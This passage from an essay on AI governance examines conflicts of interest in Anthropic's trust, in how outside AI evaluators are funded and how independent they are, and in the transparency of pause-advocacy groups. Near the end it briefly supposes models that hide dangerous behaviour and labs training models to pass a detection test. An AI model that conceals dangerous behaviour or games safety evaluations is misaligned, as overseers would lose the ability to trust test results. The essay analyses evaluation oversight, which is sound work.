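Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose "financially disinterested" trustees elect most of the board, partly addresses these conflicts of interest. The trustees would lose no money by choosing directors willing to pause. But they don't run the company from day to day, and much of what they know about its models comes from people who own shares. *What could be more topical on the EAF* calls Anthropic's governance, including the trust, weak, opaque and open to investors' influence, and complains that at least one director the trust appointed showed no visible concern about extinction. Financial disinterest removes one source of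 bias, but it doesn't make the trustees worried about AI or give them independent information.

### Outside evaluators and who pays them

In September 2026, lab leaders promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Six people from METR now work in Anthropic's offices. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that they can publish their conclusions without a company veto. However, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups in November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of groups but judged that the terms fell short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had pledged.

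Outside evaluators can check claims that readers would otherwise have to take on trust, such as whether an unreleased model has shown signs of wanting to do harm. They can't settle whether a pause would work. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also warns that their work may achieve little if they have too few resources or if their findings hardly affect the lab's decisions.

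More than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They ask that labs neither own the evaluators nor do other significant business with them, and that no payment depend on the findings. They also want evaluators to be protected against retaliatory lawsuits and to keep their funding after an unflattering report.

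Evaluators currently get their money in quite different ways:

- METR relies on donations, but has accepted free use of models from the labs.
- Transluce, a nonprofit, received 32% of its 2025 revenue from Anthropic employees and 6% from OpenAI employees, all as donations, according to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*. If Anthropic's staff halved their gifts, it would lose 16% of its revenue.
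- Apollo Research charges market rates, refuses pay that depends on the outcome and recuses staff who have a financial interest, as it explains in *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025).
- Accenture, a consulting firm, is paid by Anthropic itself. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic admitted that pooled or government funding would be better.

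The auditing experiment supports Anthropic's admission, since auditors approved a company's accounts more often when they imagined that the company had hired them. With pooled funding, every lab would pay into a common fund and someone other than the labs would choose the evaluators, so a lab that received a bad report couldn't switch to a friendlier evaluator.

Pooled funding wouldn't remove social ties. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that METR would probably fail the independence test for accountants, who are barred from auditing people they have lived with or dated, and that Anthropic could withdraw METR's access at any time.

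In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), Joe Bak-Coleman, who led the study of industry ties in social media research, complains more broadly that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund the charities that create evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. He asks how people would feel if the companies were BP and Shell. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he says the forum's detailed standard, AEF-1, overlooks past consulting and pending job offers and lets donors keep undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He imagines an evaluator who gives his lab shares to his sister and then, during the evaluation, gets a job offer from her with as much equity as he gave up.

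Rules that closed every gap would exclude most of the people who know how to test a frontier model, who have mostly worked at a lab or with people who do. A ban on labs offering evaluators jobs for a year after an evaluation would be easier to enforce than a ban on friendships between evaluators and lab staff.

### The same standards for pause groups

Bak-Coleman quotes a useful test that METR applies to its own conflicts of interest. Staff write out the full details of a conflict and consider whether publishing them would make a reasonable outsider trust METR's assessment materially less. A pause group that presents itself as an expert on the dangers of AI could apply the same test to its reports.

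MIRI could begin by publishing its donors' shares of its revenue, as Transluce does for donors who work at AI labs. Tax filings already show its leaders' salaries, but some of its largest donors are anonymous. They may have good reasons for privacy, and a group that insisted on naming them would lose some. MIRI could at least report whether these donors own stock in AI companies or their competitors.

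A group could also reduce what its staff would lose financially by changing their minds. The campaigner in the earlier example faced an expected loss of $67,500 if she recanted, because she would probably be out of work for six months. The group could eliminate that loss by promising six months' severance pay to anyone who left for that reason.

Finally, a group could publish the conditions under which it would stop asking for a pause. It might promise to stop once independent teams could find deliberately hidden dangerous behaviour in nine out of ten test models. The group would lose supporters who want a permanent ban, and labs might train their models to pass that test. If they did, the group would need to explain why the test no longer measured safety before changing the condition.
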